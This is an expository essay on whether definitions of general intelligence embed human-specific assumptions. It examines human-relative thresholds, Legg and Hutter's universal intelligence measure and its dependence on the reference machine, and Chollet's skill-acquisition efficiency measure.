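# Human-specific assumptions in conceptions of general intelligence

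## What general intelligence means and where human assumptions can enter

General intelligence is the capacity to succeed at many kinds of task in many kinds of environment, including new ones. The phrase comes from psychology, where it describes people. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) adopted it to distinguish a program that only plays chess from a system that could learn chess, read a contract and find its way across an unfamiliar city. Many who define the term want it to cover any possible mind, whether human, octopus or machine. Their critics reply that the definitions still reflect human traits, tasks and values.

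Much of the dispute is about what counts as "many" goals and environments. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, describe general intelligence as the ability to use information to reach a wide range of goals in a wide variety of environments, and they treat it as a matter of degree. Even the simplest thing that uses information to pursue goals will succeed somewhere, and no finite thing could reach every goal everywhere. Most human plans, for example, would fail in the deep sea or inside the Earth's crust. Someone therefore has to decide which kinds of breadth matter and how much is enough. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, list eight notions of generality in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system performs, the variety of data it handles, and how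 well it performs on data that wasn't used in its training. Another is whether the system's performance surprises people, which depends directly on human expectations.

Psychologists also use the idea in a statistical sense. People who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, and the general factor, or *g*, is the component their scores share. It typically accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the differences between individuals on a given test. Because *g* summarises how scores vary across a population on a particular set of tests, finding it in humans does not establish that machines' abilities would correlate in the same way. According to Chilson and Schwitzgebel, the puzzles in an IQ test at best correlate with a wider ability "in one species".

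### Three definitions that mention humans

In 1965 the British mathematician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* reprints the definition and the argument that follows it. Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would do it better than people and could design machines better than itself. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

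The more usual word today is superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom formalised in his 2014 book of that name. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote his definition of it as an intellect whose cognitive performance is far above that of humans "in virtually all domains of interest". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a more modest notion. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), written for the AI company Google DeepMind, defines it as "AI that's at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks".

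All three definitions set their threshold by comparison with humans, and without that comparison none would specify how capable the system has to be. Good requires a machine to far surpass the cleverest person at all intellectual activities. Bostrom relaxes "all" to "virtually all" and compares the machine with humans in general, while DeepMind requires only parity with humans, and only on most tasks.

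Yudkowsky (2016), in *Superintelligent*, grades machine performance within a domain as subhuman, par-human, weakly superhuman, strongly superhuman or optimal. Only "optimal", meaning that nothing could do better, is defined without reference to people. That standard works for noughts and crosses, where players know what perfect play is, but nobody knows what it would mean to run a school optimally, so a comparison with people is often the practical choice. Similarly, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, whom Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite, holds that AGI as a concept is "not intrinsically tied to any particular characteristics of human beings", and that researchers concentrate on the human level because it gives them a concrete target to test against.

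### Four places where a human assumption can enter

A human-level threshold is the easiest human assumption to spot, but others can remain in a definition that never mentions people. Such assumptions can enter separately through the point of comparison, the choice and weighting of tasks, the traits a definition presumes, and the values it presumes.

"Human-level" can refer to different levels of ability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper that accompanied DeepMind's announcement, uses a stricter category called "Exceptional AGI", which matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. A system could be as capable as an ordinary person at most tasks and still fall well short of that. Chilson and Schwitzgebel ask why the standard should be human at all, given that apes presumably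 have general intelligence too. Any such threshold also assumes that minds can be ranked on a single scale. Good (1962) imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one at the level of a baby, then, for slightly more money, "the baby Newton and better". This picture treats a lizard as having less of what Newton had, and it leaves no room for a mind that is better than Newton at some things and worse at others, and so has no definite place on the scale.

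The choice of tasks and the weight given to each matter as much. Suppose a chatbot scores 90 out of 100 on language and 20 on perception and movement, while a robot scores 50 and 70. If language gets 70 per cent of the weight, the chatbot wins by 69 to 56, but if it gets 30 per cent, the robot wins by 64 to 41. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that any such single score is arbitrary, because an equally plausible weighting will always give a very different result. The objection has less force when one system beats another at everything, since every weighting then gives the same ranking. It does apply to humans and machines, because each is better at some tasks. People pick up language easily but read slowly, hold little in working memory and do arithmetic badly. Shah and colleagues' definition leaves out physical tasks, including five-finger grasping, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel say takes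 intelligence.

Definitions can also presume traits such as autonomy, a self or a drive to improve. OpenAI's 2018 charter, as quoted by the blog Zbigatron, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Dragan and colleagues treat the capacity to act as something that developers could integrate with AGI. So a system that answered every question as well as an expert, but acted only when asked, might satisfy DeepMind's definition and fail OpenAI's. A program that runs as a thousand short-lived copies might solve problems very well without anything that corresponds to one continuing self.

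The drive to improve is easier to miss, because readers tend to supply it themselves. In Good's 1962 version, people teach the machine how it works and "ask it to design" a larger and more economical one, so the motive is theirs. His 1965 version leaves out the request and goes straight from what the machine could design to an explosion. That step requires someone or something to want better machines. Anyone who assumes that the machine wants them has added a trait that Good's definition does not contain.

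Choosing which abilities count towards general intelligence involves values. OpenAI makes this choice openly with the phrase "economically valuable work", and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that economic value is a contentious basis for setting research goals. If economic value means market price, unpaid care for a sick parent adds nothing to a system's score, however much judgement it takes. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think that definitions that are less openly economic have a version of the same problem. They compare intelligence with health and well-being, concepts that already imply a view about which conditions are desirable, and they call the trap of presenting such a view as purely technical "Presuming Value-Neutrality". One of their examples is the universal intelligence measure, a formula that scores an agent by its expected reward over all computable environments. The formula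 mentions no human goal, so showing that it contains such a view requires an argument about how it works.

### Human-derived and human-specific

Anthropocentrism means treating humans as the standard for judging other minds, as when someone denies that an octopus is intelligent because it cannot talk. Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits to something without evidence that it has them, as when someone thinks a chess program dreads losing. The first error often leads people to give an unfamiliar mind too little credit, while the second often leads them to give it credit for the wrong things. A person can make either error without the other.

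A second distinction is between human-derived criteria and human-specific traits. A criterion is human-derived if people learned it from the human example, whether or not other minds would also have to meet it. A trait is human-specific if humans have it because of their biology or history and a general intelligence could lack it.

Flight illustrates the difference. People learned about flight from birds, and an early list of what flying requires might have included feathers, flapping and some force that holds the body up. Feathers turned out to be specific to birds, since bats fly without them, and aeroplanes fly without flapping. But every heavier-than-air flier that stays up on wings needs lift. All the items on the list were bird-derived, but only some were bird-specific. People needed aerodynamics and a look at other fliers to tell which were which.

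A criterion for general intelligence is not wrong just because humans proposed it. Humans proposed every existing criterion, including the critics' own, so that objection would rule out all of them. A critic who calls a condition human-specific has to show that a mind could lack it and still succeed at many kinds of task. Likewise, anyone who calls a condition necessary has to explain why no mind could be generally intelligent without it. For example, the fact that humans reason in sentences and are generally intelligent does not prove that general intelligence requires sentences.

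Those arguments are harder to settle for minds than for wings because there is no agreed theory of intelligence comparable to aerodynamics, and the nonhuman examples are few and not very independent of the human one. Animals share much of their evolutionary history with humans, and today's language models learned largely from human writing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) thought designers would have to understand more about the human brain or human thought, and that Man would probably build the machine "in his own image". But he declined to guess the principles of later machines, which ultraintelligent machines would design.

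### Humanism and the words that resemble it

The philosophers who have written most about these questions use terms that differ mainly by a prefix. Utopia or Dystopia's *The King of Weird Futures* summarises the philosopher David Roden's account of humanism as the claim that something special, cognitively or morally, distinguishes human beings from the rest of nature. Transhumanism proposes to enhance human beings with technology. *Posthumanism, Transhumanism, Antihumanism, Metahumanism, and New Materialisms* (Ferrando, 2013) calls it "ultra-humanism" because it extends the Enlightenment's confidence in reason and progress.

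Antihumanism rejects that confidence. Ferrando describes it as a radical critique of modern rationality, progress and free will that accepts the "death of Man" announced by Michel Foucault and other French theorists. Applied to intelligence, it means that human reason has no special role in what intelligence is or becomes.

Posthumanism has at least two meanings. Critical posthumanism, which Ferrando favours, removes humans from the centre of philosophy without putting anything else there, including machines. Speculative posthumanism is a claim about what could exist. Roden (2010), in *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism*, separates this claim from the ethics of enhancement and holds that posthumans might be so unlike humans that we could not understand them in human terms. On his argument, as The Kurzweil Library's *How Human Will Posthumans Be?* puts it, assuming that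 our technological successors will be better or worse versions of ourselves "projects a human face onto an empty screen". Some transhumanists also use "posthuman" for the enhanced people they hope for.

Inhumanism, despite its name, is a form of humanism. Negarestani's *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part I* (2014) presents it as the "extended practical elaboration of humanism", in which people keep revising what being human means, discarding its supposedly evident features and preserving a few that matter. The ability to enter the space of reasons has to survive the revision. This is the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars's term for the practice in which claims are justified, challenged and revised, as opposed to merely caused. In *The Inhuman (shortened version)* (2022), a summary he says he now has objections to, Negarestani concludes that an animal or a machine with that ability could earn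 the title "human". He also calls antihumanism and the belief in a fixed human essence "two faces of the same coin". Critics also use "inhuman" for the philosopher Nick Land's very different view, so "rational inhumanism" is a safer label for Negarestani's.

### The question and the positions

Definitions of general intelligence impose conditions, openly or not. These writers disagree about which of the conditions anything must meet to succeed at many kinds of task in many kinds of environment, and which ones humans just happen to meet.

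Those who propose formal definitions, especially Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, try to avoid human-specific assumptions by defining intelligence without reference to humans. Others deliberately use humans as the measure because they want to know when machines can do what people do. Land's antihumanism gives human reason no authority over what intelligence may become, though Triple Ampersand's *Skeletal Frameworks Against Abject Rot* (2020) argues that his idea of the inhuman still depends on an image of the human. Roden thinks that nobody can list the conditions in advance, and his *Disconnection at the Limit* (2018) rejects accounts of the subject based on human experience or social practice. Negarestani, by contrast, bases his account on social practice and holds that reasons bind any genuine intelligence, whichever species first gave them. Pluralists such as Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt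 that all minds can be placed on one scale, and social critics such as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues ask who chose the conditions and what they hoped to achieve with them.

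## Defining intelligence as success across all computable environments

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to define intelligence without mentioning humans, though they deliberately derived their criterion from human ideas of intelligence. They collected definitions from psychologists and other experts, looked for what these had in common, and arrived at "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They wanted the criterion to cover dogs, flies, robots and chatbots as well as people, which existing tests could not do. An IQ score only compares a person with other people. Results of animal tests depend on which senses the experimenter appeals to; rats, for example, learn some relationships much more easily by smell.

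### From agent to formula

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent is anything that receives signals and sends signals back. Formally, it is a rule that takes the whole history of these signals and assigns a probability to each possible next action. A computer program and a person pressing buttons on a keyboard both fit this description. What happens inside an agent doesn't affect how intelligent it is under this definition. Legg and Hutter accept that an impossibly large look-up table of prepared answers would count as intelligent if it succeeded widely enough, and they treat consciousness and understanding as relevant only if they measurably affect performance.

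An environment is a rule that assigns a probability to what the agent observes next, given the history so far. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If they are biased, an intelligent player notices after some rounds and changes the guess.

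To pursue a goal, an agent also has to find out what the goal is. People can explain goals to each other in words, but a dog can't follow an explanation, so a trainer uses treats. Similarly, Legg and Hutter have every environment send the agent a reward, a number between 0 and 1, with each observation. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible. Different environments reward different things, so this one goal can represent winning at chess, finding food or solving a puzzle.

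Suppose one agent earns 0.9 per round from the start, while another averages 0.2 for 80 rounds of exploration and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the explorer leads by 936 to 900. To avoid settling such cases with a discount rate they chose themselves, Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so each environment already fixes how much early and late rewards count. The value V(p, m) is agent p's expected total reward in environment m, and it lies between 0 and 1.

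The last step combines the values from different environments into one score. Legg and Hutter include every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. There are infinitely many of these, so equal weights are impossible, and they give simpler environments more weight. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K(m), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces m on a chosen universal computer, the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, whereas a long random string usually has no short program. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so the weight is 2^(−K(m)). The full definition is:

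Υ(p) = Σ 2^(−K(m)) × V(p, m)

Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence, and Σ is a sum over every computable environment m with bounded reward. In principle, one would multiply the agent's expected reward in each environment by that environment's weight and add the results.

The preference for simple environments comes from Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. Legg and Hutter illustrate it with an IQ test question in which the test-taker must give the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people answer 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits the four numbers and gives 58, but testers mark 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler. Legg and Hutter conclude that people consider it intelligent to use the razor, and they weight environments so that agents that use it do better on average.

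The resulting order is plausible for simple cases. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, scores very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and it can do nothing else. A program that only records which actions have led to reward after which observations scores higher, and versions with more memory or some ability to plan score higher still. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had designed earlier, scores highest. It considers every computable environment that might have produced its history, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer could run it, because no program can calculate K in general. For the same reason, *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) points out, the definition is hard to turn into a practical test.

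Legg and Hutter call their measure "in no way anthropocentric", and the case for calling it universal is strong. It sets no conditions on an agent's body, senses, language or inner workings. It also sets almost none on the environments, since nothing in standard physics is known to be impossible for a computer to simulate. Computation doesn't seem specific to any culture or species, because every general model of computation proposed so far has the same power. Legg and Hutter also leave open how well people would score. Much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, and they suspect that some learning algorithms might compare well with it.

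### Intelligence as optimisation power

In blog posts from 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a related measure that doesn't use a reward signal. He ranks the possible outcomes by the agent's preferences and calculates what fraction are at least as good as the one the agent brought about. The smaller the fraction, the greater the agent's optimisation power. An agent that achieves its favourite out of 1,024 outcomes has halved the possibilities ten times, which Yudkowsky counts as ten bits. He defines intelligence as the ability to do this efficiently and across many domains. Humans, for example, can learn to build both hives like bees and dams like beavers.

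Yudkowsky counts how efficiently an agent uses resources as part of its intelligence, while Legg and Hutter do not. They write that if a rat could solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person merely because its brain was smaller.

Yudkowsky's account doesn't assume human preferences either, but it does require a way of counting outcomes. If there are eight possible outcomes and the agent achieves the best one, it scores three bits. If someone then describes the worst outcome in more detail, splitting it into nine, the total rises to sixteen and the same achievement scores four bits. Legg and Hutter's formula has a similar problem, which mathematicians have studied in much more detail.

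### How the reference machine changes the ranking

K(m) has no value until someone chooses a reference machine. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) compares this choice to choosing a programming language. Chess is a very short program in a language with a built-in command for its rules, and a longer one in a language without that command.

Suppose environment A takes 2 bits to specify on one machine and environment B takes 5, while on another machine A takes 5 and B takes 2. One agent earns the full reward in A and nothing in B, and another does the reverse. Ignoring all other environments, their scores are as follows.

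| | First machine | Second machine |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of A | 2 bits | 5 bits |
| Cost of B | 5 bits | 2 bits |
| Score of the agent that succeeds only in A | 0.25 | 0.031 |
| Score of the agent that succeeds only in B | 0.031 | 0.25 |

Each agent behaves exactly as before, but the ranking flips.

The invariance theorem does not rule this out. Any universal machine can imitate any other if it first runs a translation program, so switching machines changes K by at most the length of that program, however complex the object is. For a file of a million bits, a difference of a few hundred hardly matters. But the formula uses K as an exponent, so changing K by a constant amount multiplies or divides the weight by a constant factor. In the example, K changes by only 3 bits for each environment, but each weight changes by a factor of 8, and the ratio between the two weights changes by a factor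 of 64. If the translation program were 100 bits long, a weight could change by a factor of about 10^30. The simplest environments have most of the total weight, and for them the constant can be as large as K itself.

Legg and Hutter admit that they have "not entirely removed the problem" of bias, because changing the reference machine can change how agents rank. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machines are simple.

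Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how large the effect could be. They begin by contrasting prediction with action. A program that predicts a sequence sees the next item whether or not it guessed correctly, so a poor choice of reference machine causes only a limited number of errors. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. If its reference machine leads it to predict disaster from an action, it may never try that action and so never get the evidence that would correct the prediction.

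Their proof uses such an expectation. They take any policy that a computer could carry out and construct an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows it, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. They then choose a reference machine on which this environment is very simple, so AIXI considers it very probable. AIXI follows the policy as long as the policy offers more than a tiny expected reward. If the policy predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI does the same and performs worse than random guessing. AIXI never sees evidence against the penalty, because the environment behaves normally while AIXI follows the policy.

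An AIXI built with one reference machine can therefore score arbitrarily close to the minimum when its intelligence is measured with another. For example, the measure can give 99 per cent of the weight to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while some other agents score at least 0.99. Conversely, for any computable policy, even doing nothing, there is a reference machine that puts its score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

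Leike and Hutter prove that, over all computable environments, no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. If one agent outscores another in some environment, the two must act differently at some point, and a different environment rewards the losing agent's action and punishes the alternative. Any ranking of one agent above another therefore depends on how the environments are weighted. Leike and Hutter call Legg and Hutter's measure "entirely subjective".

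These proofs show that bad universal machines exist, though Leike and Hutter describe the ones they constructed as unnatural. The definition of a universal machine allows the choice of machine to determine whether a person is rated more intelligent than a thermostat, so anyone who wants to rule this out must add a further condition and justify it. The proofs do not show that choosing between two ordinary programming languages would change the rating.

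### Why some weighting is unavoidable

Weighting all environments equally would avoid the need to choose weights, but no method would then rank above another. Suppose a program sees the binary digits 0, 0, 0 and has to predict the next one. Half of all possible sequences that start this way continue with 0 and half with 1. If every sequence counts equally, predicting 0 is as good as predicting 1, and seeing more digits doesn't change this. David Wolpert and William Macready proved the best-known results of this kind in the 1990s, under the name "no free lunch". Averaged evenly over all possible problems, every method does equally well, so a method can only do better on some problems by doing worse on others.

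Some critics concluded from the no-free-lunch theorem that universal intelligence was impossible. Legg and Hutter correctly reply that the theorem doesn't apply, since they do not weight environments equally. But this means that agents can be ranked only because the weights are unequal. François Chollet, a critic of the measure, uses the same theorem to argue for tying tests to humans' built-in knowledge.

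Any positive weights on an infinite list of environments that add up to a finite total must shrink towards zero, so a score of this kind has to favour some environments and nearly ignore almost all the rest. Legg and Hutter use Occam's razor to decide which ones to favour. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to the razor. Legg and Hutter do support the razor partly on the grounds that people consider it rational and write IQ tests that reward it. But the preference need not be specific to humans, since any animal in a world with stable regularities gains by expecting them to continue. K may not capture that kind of simplicity, however, because it depends on the choice of machine.

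### One reward and a fixed boundary

Even before any weighting, the framework assumes that a single reward number can put every outcome on one scale, with definite rates of exchange. A person who cares about both loyalty and honesty may have no such rate. The position of zero can also matter. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) compares a slot machine that always pays between 0 and 1 dollars with one that always pays between −1 and 0. The machines differ only by a dollar per play, but a sensible player should never leave the first and should leave the second immediately. So when an agent can quit, a convention about where to put zero affects what counts as intelligent behaviour.

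Legg and Hutter concede that it is awkward for the reward to come from the environment, since human pain comes from the body's interpretation of events. Moving the reward inside the agent would make the framework meaningless, because a perfect agent could give itself the maximum reward forever. They say a more accurate model would have a separate goal system between the agent and the environment, but for convenience they treat the goal system as part of the environment.

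The formula does not specify where the agent ends and the environment begins, either. *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (Bennett, 2023) gives the example of someone who solves a mathematical problem with pen and paper. Counting the paper as part of the agent, rather than the environment, makes the agent more capable because the paper adds to the person's limited memory. The formula also cannot represent events that change an agent other than through its inputs, such as a blow to the head.

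These assumptions fit a laboratory animal in a box, with an experimenter who decides what counts as success, and none of them is specific to humans. Legg and Hutter themselves liken their reward to the conditioning of animals.

### Bennett's alternative

In *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Bennett (2025) treats the reference machine and the boundary as parts of the same mistake, which he calls computational dualism. Descartes thought an immaterial mind controlled the body through the pineal gland. In Bennett's view, AI researchers have replaced the mind with software and the gland with a Turing machine.

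Bennett writes f₁ for the software, f₂ for the hardware that runs it, and f₃ for the world, including the people who decide whether the system has done its job. Success depends on the combination of all three, f₃(f₂(f₁)). The same chess program may win on a fast computer and lose on time on a slow one. Bennett therefore thinks it is pointless to say how intelligent the software is by itself. He adds that using the universal measure means accepting the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, because the measure makes intelligence separable from goals.

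Bennett's own definition builds on the AI researcher Pei Wang's idea that intelligence is adaptation with limited resources. Bennett treats a body, its surroundings and its goals together as a task, and calls one system more adaptable than another if it completes every task the other completes and more. This comparison requires no weights, but it leaves many pairs unranked, including the two agents in the worked example, each of which succeeds where the other fails. Over all computable environments it would rank no pairs, for the reason Leike and Hutter gave, so it is useful only when something limits the set of tasks.

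Bennett's 2023 paper limits the vocabulary to an "abstraction layer", the finite set of facts that a particular embodied system can register or bring about. Within it, Bennett prefers "weak" rules to simple ones: when several rules fit the known examples, the learner should adopt the one that rules out the fewest further possibilities. He reports that in experiments on binary arithmetic, this raised the rate of successful generalisation by 110 to 500 per cent compared with choosing the simplest rule, though these experiments cover only a narrow kind of problem. His proof that weakness is the best guide also assumes that all tasks in the vocabulary are equally likely, on the grounds that any other assumption would favour some goals. But a different vocabulary divides the world into different tasks, and treating the tasks in one vocabulary as equally likely does not make those in another equally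 likely. Bennett has a principled reason for using a system's own vocabulary, since its body supplies one, but the choice of vocabulary becomes a problem again when he wants to compare systems with different bodies.

Bennett criticises definitions based on human performance as anthropocentric and hard to quantify, but his own definition of AGI also refers to humans. He calls a system an AGI if it "adapts at least as generally as a human scientist". His account of adaptability does not mention people, but it doesn't determine how much adaptability a system needs to count as an AGI.

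### General relative to what?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, accepts that the choice is unavoidable and makes it part of the definition. He argues that the claim that a system is an AGI is undefined, and so neither true nor false, unless it specifies a set of tasks, how likely each task is, how to measure performance, and what resources the system may use. Under those specifications, the system must then meet conditions such as breadth, transfer of learning and robustness.

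Majumdar proves that the same system can be an AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. This result is limited because it compares a distribution containing only a task the system does well with one containing only a task it does badly, and nobody would call success at a single task general. Another of his theorems is more informative. If the definition allows failure on at most 5 per cent of tasks and a system fails on 1 per cent, moving a little over 4 per cent of the distribution to a task the system cannot do disqualifies it. Majumdar says that arbitrarily small changes can have this effect, but that is true only of a system already at the limit. A system that fails less often than the definition allows still qualifies after any change smaller than the difference.

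He also shows that requiring good average performance under every possible distribution amounts to requiring good performance on every task, which rules out a definition of generality that holds for any distribution. This doesn't refute Legg and Hutter, because they specify a distribution, the weights 2^(−K(m)). But those weights depend on the choice of reference machine, so a claim that one agent is more intelligent than another is incomplete unless it specifies the machine.

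### Attempts to justify a choice

The obvious defence is to look for a natural reference machine. Legg and Hutter suggest limiting the number of states and symbols it may have. The physicist Markus Müller asked how often each machine would imitate each of the others if it ran random programs, and looked for a stable set of probabilities that would show which machines were simplest. Leike and Hutter report that no such set exists. They also consider requiring a short translation program between the chosen machine and a standard one, but the standard machine must then be chosen too. A short translation in one direction also doesn't rule out bad choices, because a machine that makes AIXI follow an arbitrary policy until its expected reward falls to 0.01 can run the ordinary machine's programs with only 7 extra bits.

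Alexander and Hutter propose a condition with a clearer rationale. Treating positive numbers as good and negative numbers as bad is only a convention, so an environment and its mirror image, in which every reward changes sign, should be equally complex. On a machine that meets this condition, an agent that ignores rewards scores exactly zero, which seems right. But they also prove that anyone can convert any reference machine into one that meets the condition, by making every program begin with a keyword for one convention or the other, and this leaves the machine's other biases in place. In the worked example, the conversion would typically add one bit to the complexity of every environment. A and B would still differ by 3 bits, in opposite directions on the two machines, so the ranking would still flip.

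They also suggest that dependence on the machine "could be considered a feature", because there are many kinds of intelligence. A machine on which chess environments are easy to program would give a measure of chess intelligence. This is a reasonable use of the formula, but those who use it this way can no longer claim that the formula alone identifies general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who reject any single scale of intelligence, could accept most of this suggestion.

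Defenders can instead weight environments by how readily the laws of physics produce them, since every agent that anyone will ever test lives in the same universe under the same laws. An octopus, a human and a robot all deal with gravity and friction, and a machine on which "do nothing" scores highest would not describe their world. This is the most promising reply, because it gives a reason for the weights that no species invented. However, it narrows the definition from any possible mind to minds in this universe, and may still leave it too broad, because most of the universe is nearly empty space, where little that anyone calls intelligence would help. Someone still has to decide whether to count the deep sea, the surface of the Earth or an office, because physical law does not determine that choice.

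### Human or merely arbitrary

Legg and Hutter's formula leaves the choice of reference machine open, and depending on that choice, almost any behaviour can earn the top score, including doing nothing. Legg and Hutter also doubted that humans would score especially well. A measure with a human bias would favour people, or creatures like them, whichever machine was chosen. The choice is therefore arbitrary rather than specifically human, and the charge of anthropocentrism does not apply to the mathematics.

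The criticism applies more strongly to people who use the mathematics. The definition leaves the choice of machine open, so they have to pick one, and human preferences can easily influence that choice unnoticed. The machines available to them are human products. Programming languages have short commands for what programmers often need, such as adding numbers, sorting lists and printing text, so environments built from those operations would receive extra weight. A researcher who rejects a machine as "unnatural" may also be reporting what seems natural to a person with mathematical training.

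The two faults also need different remedies. Studying other minds can expose a human bias, much as bats showed that flight doesn't require feathers. But it can't settle an arbitrary choice of reference machine, because if each species used a different one, each would get a different ranking. Settling that choice requires a purpose, and one common purpose is to find out when machines can do what people do.

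## Using humans as the measure on purpose

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, wanted a measure that would guide work on machines with human-like general intelligence and allow fair comparisons with people. He rejects Legg and Hutter's single absolute scale and concludes that "an anthropocentric frame of reference is not only legitimate, it is necessary". Most of his argument, though, is about learning and would apply to any species.

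### Skill that developers can buy

In the 1970s, many researchers expected that a program that played chess well would need planning, learning and memory, because people use all of these when they play. When Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, researchers had learned how to build a chess computer but little about human thought. Chollet argues that high skill is good evidence of intelligence in people but not in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, using abilities that are also useful for many other tasks. A machine can reach the same level without those abilities. On this account, judging a machine's intelligence by its skill is an anthropocentric mistake, because it assumes that machines acquire skills as people do.

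Chollet describes two ways to give a system skill without making it more intelligent. One is to build in priors, his term for what a system knows before it meets a task. If an engineer solves a type of IQ puzzle and writes the solution into a program, the only intelligence involved is the engineer's. The other is unlimited practice. Chollet imagines a table that pairs situations with good responses. Given a new situation, the system looks up the most similar one in the table and uses its response. With enough entries, it could master any given video game but would be useless at anything else.

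His real-world example is OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It could use only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, players below champion level found ways to beat it reliably.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a stated range of tasks. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice at unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. Simplified, his formula is:

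I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × G / (P + E)]

ω is the value the evaluator places on the task, and θ is the skill the system reaches. The other three terms are fractions of the information, measured by Chollet as Kolmogorov complexity, in the shortest program that solves the task. P is the part the system already contained, and E is the relevant new information it received during practice. G, the generalisation difficulty, is the part the system would still lack even with both its built-in knowledge and the shortest program that performs perfectly during practice. If that program also passes the final test, G is zero and the task adds nothing to the score, because the system never had to handle anything new.

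Suppose three systems learn a card game and all reach a skill of 0.8. The evaluator sets ω at 1. The first two systems start with a tenth of the solution. One needs 10 rounds to reach that skill and the other needs 100, and each round from which they can still learn adds 0.04 to E. A programmer has written nine tenths of the solution into the third system, so its G can be at most 0.1.

| | Quick learner | Slow learner | Pre-programmed system |
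|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in knowledge (P) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Experience (E) | 0.4 | 4.0 | 0.1 |
| Generalisation difficulty (G) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Skill (θ) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Score | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

A test of skill would give all three the same score. On Chollet's measure, the quick learner scores about eight times as high as the slow one and ten times as high as the pre-programmed one. The slow learner's E exceeds 1 because it sees the same information many times before learning it.

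As with Legg and Hutter's formula, nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, and they depend on the choice of reference machine. That choice matters less here because complexity is not an exponent, and it matters mainly when the shortest solution is short. Chollet thinks fully measuring a system's prior knowledge would be impractical. He recommends comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge and can learn the same tasks to the same level of skill.

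*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. An elderly doctor who learns new techniques slowly may still make excellent judgements about difficult patients, but Chollet's formula doesn't count the judgement she already has. Chollet says that his definition is a tool for guiding research and that others may be valid for other purposes.

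### Why Chollet chooses human tasks

Humans enter the formula only when someone chooses the tasks and their values. Chollet argues for choosing human tasks and values by comparing intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and throw well, so a statistician could extract a general factor of fitness from their results. But the fittest person alive would die on the surface of Venus. Human bodies can do far more than they evolved for, including climbing Everest, but they are still unsuited to almost everywhere in the universe.

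Chollet thinks minds follow the same pattern. People are good at quickly finding the shortest route through a small number of points on a map. When researchers asked for the longest route instead, people did worse than the very simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. People also pack flat shapes well, solid shapes less well, and four-dimensional shapes hardly at all. Chollet attributes this to their reliance on perceptual abilities that evolved for moving around in the world.

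If human intelligence is specialised in this way, people have no universal ability for psychologists to discover and engineers to copy. Any measure needs a range of tasks, and Chollet says the value of one range over another is entirely subjective. He chooses human tasks because they are the only ones that "we can meaningfully approach and assess" at present. He does not deny that very different intelligences could exist or have value.

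A fair comparison also requires similar built-in knowledge, so Chollet has to specify what people start with. He uses a theory from developmental psychology called core knowledge, which identifies four sets of innate assumptions:

- Objects hold together as they move, don't appear from nowhere or vanish, and affect each other only by contact.
- Some objects are agents, which have goals and pursue them efficiently.
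- Small numbers of things can be compared, added and subtracted.
- Space has a basic geometry, including distance, direction, and inside and outside.

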